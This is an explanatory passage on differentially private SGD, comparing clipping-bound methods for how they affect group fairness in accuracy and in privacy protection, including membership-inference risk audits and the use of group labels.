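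On the digits, Z started at 50, C₀ was 1 and η was 0.1, so the method began as DPSGD with a clipping bound of 50 and a learning rate of 0.002. The ordinary DPSGD in the comparison had a bound of 1 and a learning rate of 0.01. The comparison therefore shows that a high clipping bound with a suitable learning rate beats a low bound with the settings of the original digit experiment, but not that global scaling beats well-tuned DPSGD. When Xu and colleagues raised the common bound to 5, the difference between the digits was 9.5 points, smaller than the 12.8 under DPSGD-Global-Adapt, although the networks and budgets differed.

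The learning rates also favoured the global methods. On Adult, Esipova and colleagues used 0.01 for DPSGD, DPSGD-F and the penalty method, but 0.2 for DPSGD-Global-Adapt and 1 for DPSGD-Global. With these settings, DPSGD-Global-Adapt matched the non-private model for both men and women at a total ε of 3.41. The non-private model was also trained at a rate of 0.01, so it may not have been fully trained, which would make the measured cost of privacy too low.

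Demelius and colleagues tested DPSGD-Global-Adapt over the same wide range of settings as DPSGD. They concluded that it may not be a robust solution, because its results depend on the choice of settings. The equivalence suggests why, since C₀ only multiplies the learning rate once Z is fixed. Their search included values of C₀ from 0.01 to 1 and learning rates from 0.0001 to 0.1, so with ordinary gradient descent the effective step could vary by a factor of 100,000. A low C₀ in DPSGD-Global-Adapt shortens all gradients, not just the long ones as in DPSGD.

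### When the bound follows the majority

An adaptive bound can also fail to adjust to a small group's gradients. DPSGD-Global-Adapt moves Z towards a level where about a tenth of gradients are longer than τZ. The 8s are only about 1 per cent of the training images, so all their gradients can be longer than τZ without causing Z to rise.

Zhao and colleagues treat this method as one case of a wider family of adaptive rules. Their general update is

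new C = max(C_LB, C · exp(η_C · (share − γ))),

where "share" is a noisy estimate of the proportion of gradients longer than τC, γ is its target, and C_LB is a lower limit on the bound. Earlier adaptive methods have no such limit, so their C_LB is zero.

Zhao and colleagues set γ = 0.5, τ = 2.5 and η_C = 0.2. The clipping bound C falls whenever fewer than half the gradients are longer than 2.5C, as happens once the model fits the majority. If no gradients exceeded that length, C would fall by about 10 per cent a step and reach a thousandth of its starting value in 69 steps. The method divides clipped gradients by C, so the steps do not become shorter as C falls, but the majority increasingly determines their direction.

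A positive C_LB stops this decline. In the earlier example of estimating a mean, Zhao and colleagues found that the estimate then ends up approximately at the right answer, 0.4, instead of 0. How close it gets depends on C_LB, because the estimate settles at two thirds of any fixed bound below 0.6. A C_LB of 0.1 would leave it at about 0.07.

The researchers tested the rule on digits with few 8s and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. Its classes are equally common, but pullovers, coats and shirts are easy to confuse. With each method's settings tuned separately, the lower limit raised accuracy on the worst class by more than 10 points over adaptive clipping without a limit, 5 points over a constant bound, and 7 points over automatic clipping, which scales gradients to nearly the same length regardless of size. A fixed limit of 0.1 worked almost as well as a tuned one.

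The 5-point gain over a constant bound is the most informative, because DPSGD with a tuned constant bound is the obvious alternative. The benefit was clearest at medium and large budgets. It was less consistent at very small total budgets when Zhao and colleagues counted tuning toward the privacy budget. In their comparison with earlier adaptive clipping, they used a target of a half instead of a tenth. A lower target keeps the bound nearer the longest gradients, so the comparison does not show how DPSGD-Global-Adapt would do with its original settings.

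### Smooth clipping

Soleymani and colleagues' SoftAdaClip multiplies each gradient by tanh(C/|g_i|) instead of cutting it off at C. The tanh function rises smoothly from 0 towards 1. The resulting gradient is always shorter than C, so the usual noise is enough. The bound adapts during training, as in the methods above, but it has no lower limit.

Soleymani and colleagues argue that ordinary clipping removes the difference between a gradient of length 20 and one of length 1,000. Their own formula removes almost all of it when C = 1, as the table shows.

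| Original length | Ordinary clipping | Smooth clipping |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.96 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.999 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.000 |

Smooth clipping mostly shortens gradients with norms close to C. This raises the weight of very long gradients relative to those by up to about 31 per cent, but it still removes the differences in length among the very long ones.

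The measured benefit also comes mostly from adaptation. Smooth clipping with a fixed C produced a smaller difference in loss between two groups than DPSGD in only 6 of 13 comparisons. SoftAdaClip, which also adapts C, reduced the average difference between groups by 8 to 48 per cent compared with ordinary adaptive clipping in five of six settings. In the sixth, a simple network trained on Adult with an initial C of 0.1, it increased the average difference by about 10 per cent. The gradients there were relatively short, and smooth clipping shortened them further.

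The largest reported reduction, 87 per cent compared with DPSGD, comes from a setting in which DPSGD barely worked. With C = 0.01, DPSGD had an accuracy of 63 per cent and an F1 score of 0.01. Compared with ordinary adaptive clipping in the same setting, the reduction was 16.5 per cent.

SoftAdaClip often lowered everyone's loss, which also narrows the difference between groups. For intensive-care patients, the average difference in loss between older and younger people fell from 10.5 under DPSGD to 5.3 under SoftAdaClip. The relative difference hardly changed, with the older group's loss going from 1.24 to 1.23 times the younger group's.

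Soleymani and colleagues also compare SoftAdaClip on Adult with the results of Esipova and colleagues for DPSGD-Global-Adapt. The difference in loss between men and women was 0.17 with SoftAdaClip and 0.21 with DPSGD-Global-Adapt. But SoftAdaClip had higher losses for both sexes, at 0.53 against 0.39 for men and 0.36 against 0.18 for women. Esipova and colleagues found that private training added almost no loss for either sex, so most of the 0.21 difference was already present without privacy.

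### Equal accuracy loss, unequal protection

Separate clipping bounds also change how well DPSGD protects each group. Suppose the noise is Laplace noise of scale C_max/ε, where C_max is the largest group bound. A member of group k can move the gradient sum by at most C^k, so adding or removing that person changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of

exp(ε · C^k/C_max).

For someone in group k, the effective budget for the step is therefore C^k/C_max times the nominal one. In the two-group batch, the effective ε is the nominal 0.4 for group B and 0.13 for group A. Xu and colleagues present this difference as part of the design, in which groups that lose less accuracy to privacy receive stronger protection and the groups' accuracy losses become more equal.

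Over a whole run with Gaussian noise, the groups' total ε values are not in the same ratio as their clipping bounds. If the bound is 3 for the 8s and 2 for every other digit throughout the digit experiment, the noise multiplier is 0.8 for the 8s and 1.2 for the others. The moments accountant then gives a total ε of 6.55 for the 8s and about 3.1 for the others, whereas scaling 6.55 by the ratio of the bounds would give the others 4.4.

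Esipova and colleagues write that DPSGD-F gives all groups the same theoretical guarantee, and that groups with smaller clipping bounds may be better protected against real attacks. This is consistent with the calculation above. The published ε has to cover every record, including those from the group with the largest bound, while the smaller ε applies only to people in groups with smaller bounds. If the noise is scaled to the largest bound, nobody's guarantee is weaker than the published one.

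Protection is also unequal without group labels or group-specific bounds. In a step of ordinary DPSGD with C = 1, the noise is ten times as large relative to a gradient of length 0.1 as to one that reaches the bound, so the person with the shorter gradient is better protected. Groups that the model fits badly, and whose gradients stay long, can therefore lose the most accuracy and have the least protection. Scaling every gradient by the same factor preserves these differences in length. With Z = 50, a gradient of length 1 contributes a fiftieth as much as one of length 50, whereas DPSGD with C = 1 clips the longer gradient to length 1, so both contribute equally.

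### Clipping for equal privacy risk

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fairness of Privacy Protection*, measured how exposed different groups are to membership inference attacks, which try to tell from a model's output whether a record was in its training data. For each audit they trained 400 models, leaving each record out of half of them. For each record, they chose the loss threshold that best separated the models trained with it from those trained without it. A record's risk is twice the attack's success rate minus 1, so random guessing gives zero. A group's risk is the average over its members.

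In models trained without privacy on handwritten digits, groups that contributed more to the gradient had higher risk. Yang and colleagues therefore proposed DP-SGD-S, which clips those groups more tightly. In each step it compares the length of the group's average gradient, L^k, with that of the whole batch, L, after a first round of clipping and noise. The group's bound is then

C^k = C · min(τ, L/L^k),

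where τ is a cap, usually 2, that stops the noise from growing too much. As in DPSGD-F, the final noise follows the largest group bound.

The table shows the difference in risk between the most and least exposed groups, in percentage points, at a total ε of 10.

| Data and groups | Without privacy | DPSGD | DP-SGD-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits: ten classes | 4.9 | 3.5 | 2.9 |
| Adult: men and women | 0.42 | 0.27 | 0.16 |
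| Faces: five ethnic groups | 1.75 | 1.19 | 0.74 |

Compared with DPSGD, DP-SGD-S lowered accuracy by about 2 points on the digits and the faces, and hardly at all on Adult. Reducing the privacy budget had a larger effect on the digits. Ordinary DPSGD at ε = 1 had a difference in risk of 1.8 points, but its accuracy was 89 per cent, compared with 93 per cent for DP-SGD-S at ε = 10. On the faces at ε = 1, DP-SGD-S did not reduce the difference in risk.

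It is uncertain how much of the benefit comes from measuring each group's contribution. The method adds noise to every coordinate of the vectors it measures, so the noise can be larger than the sum of the gradients. In a network with 25,000 parameters, for example, noise with a standard deviation of 5 has a length of about 790, while the sum of 256 gradients clipped at length 1 has a length of at most 256. When the noise is this large, the ratio L/L^k depends mainly on group size, and groups of equal size get almost the same bound.

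DPSGD-F and DP-SGD-S can conflict. In the digit dataset with few 8s, the 8s have long gradients, so DPSGD-F gives them a higher clipping bound to protect their accuracy. If those gradients also make the 8s' average contribution large, DP-SGD-S gives them a lower bound to protect their privacy. Yang and colleagues report that their method did not make outcomes less fair overall, but they used equal numbers of each digit, so they did not test the hardest case, in which one digit is rare.

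### Whether to use group labels

DPSGD-F, reweighting, the penalty method and DP-SGD-S all need to know each training example's group. When the groups are the classes the model predicts, as with the digits, the data already include it, but when the groups are defined by sex or ethnicity, someone has to collect it. Esipova and colleagues object that collecting it exposes people to further harm if the data leak, and that regulated industries may not be allowed to collect or use such labels. They also object to treating people differently in training because of their group.

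Group labels let a clipping rule respond to a particular group's accuracy loss, but only if someone has defined that group in advance. On Adult, high earners probably lost the most accuracy, and a separate clipping bound for each sex addresses their loss only indirectly. Xu and colleagues suggest that future work adapt the clipping to individual examples, which could also help minorities nobody has identified.

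Clipping rules that do not use group labels in training still need them for evaluation, because comparing accuracy between groups requires knowing who belongs to each one. A labelled test set smaller than the training set may be enough for this.

Rules that depend only on gradient length also treat mislabelled examples like rare but correct ones. Mislabelled examples produce long gradients, which is why researchers who audit private training often plant them as test records. Raising a shared clipping bound therefore gives wrong labels more influence along with the rare, correct examples. DPSGD-F offers some protection if the groups are large enough to count reliably, because a few wrong labels hardly change the fraction of a large group's gradients that are clipped.
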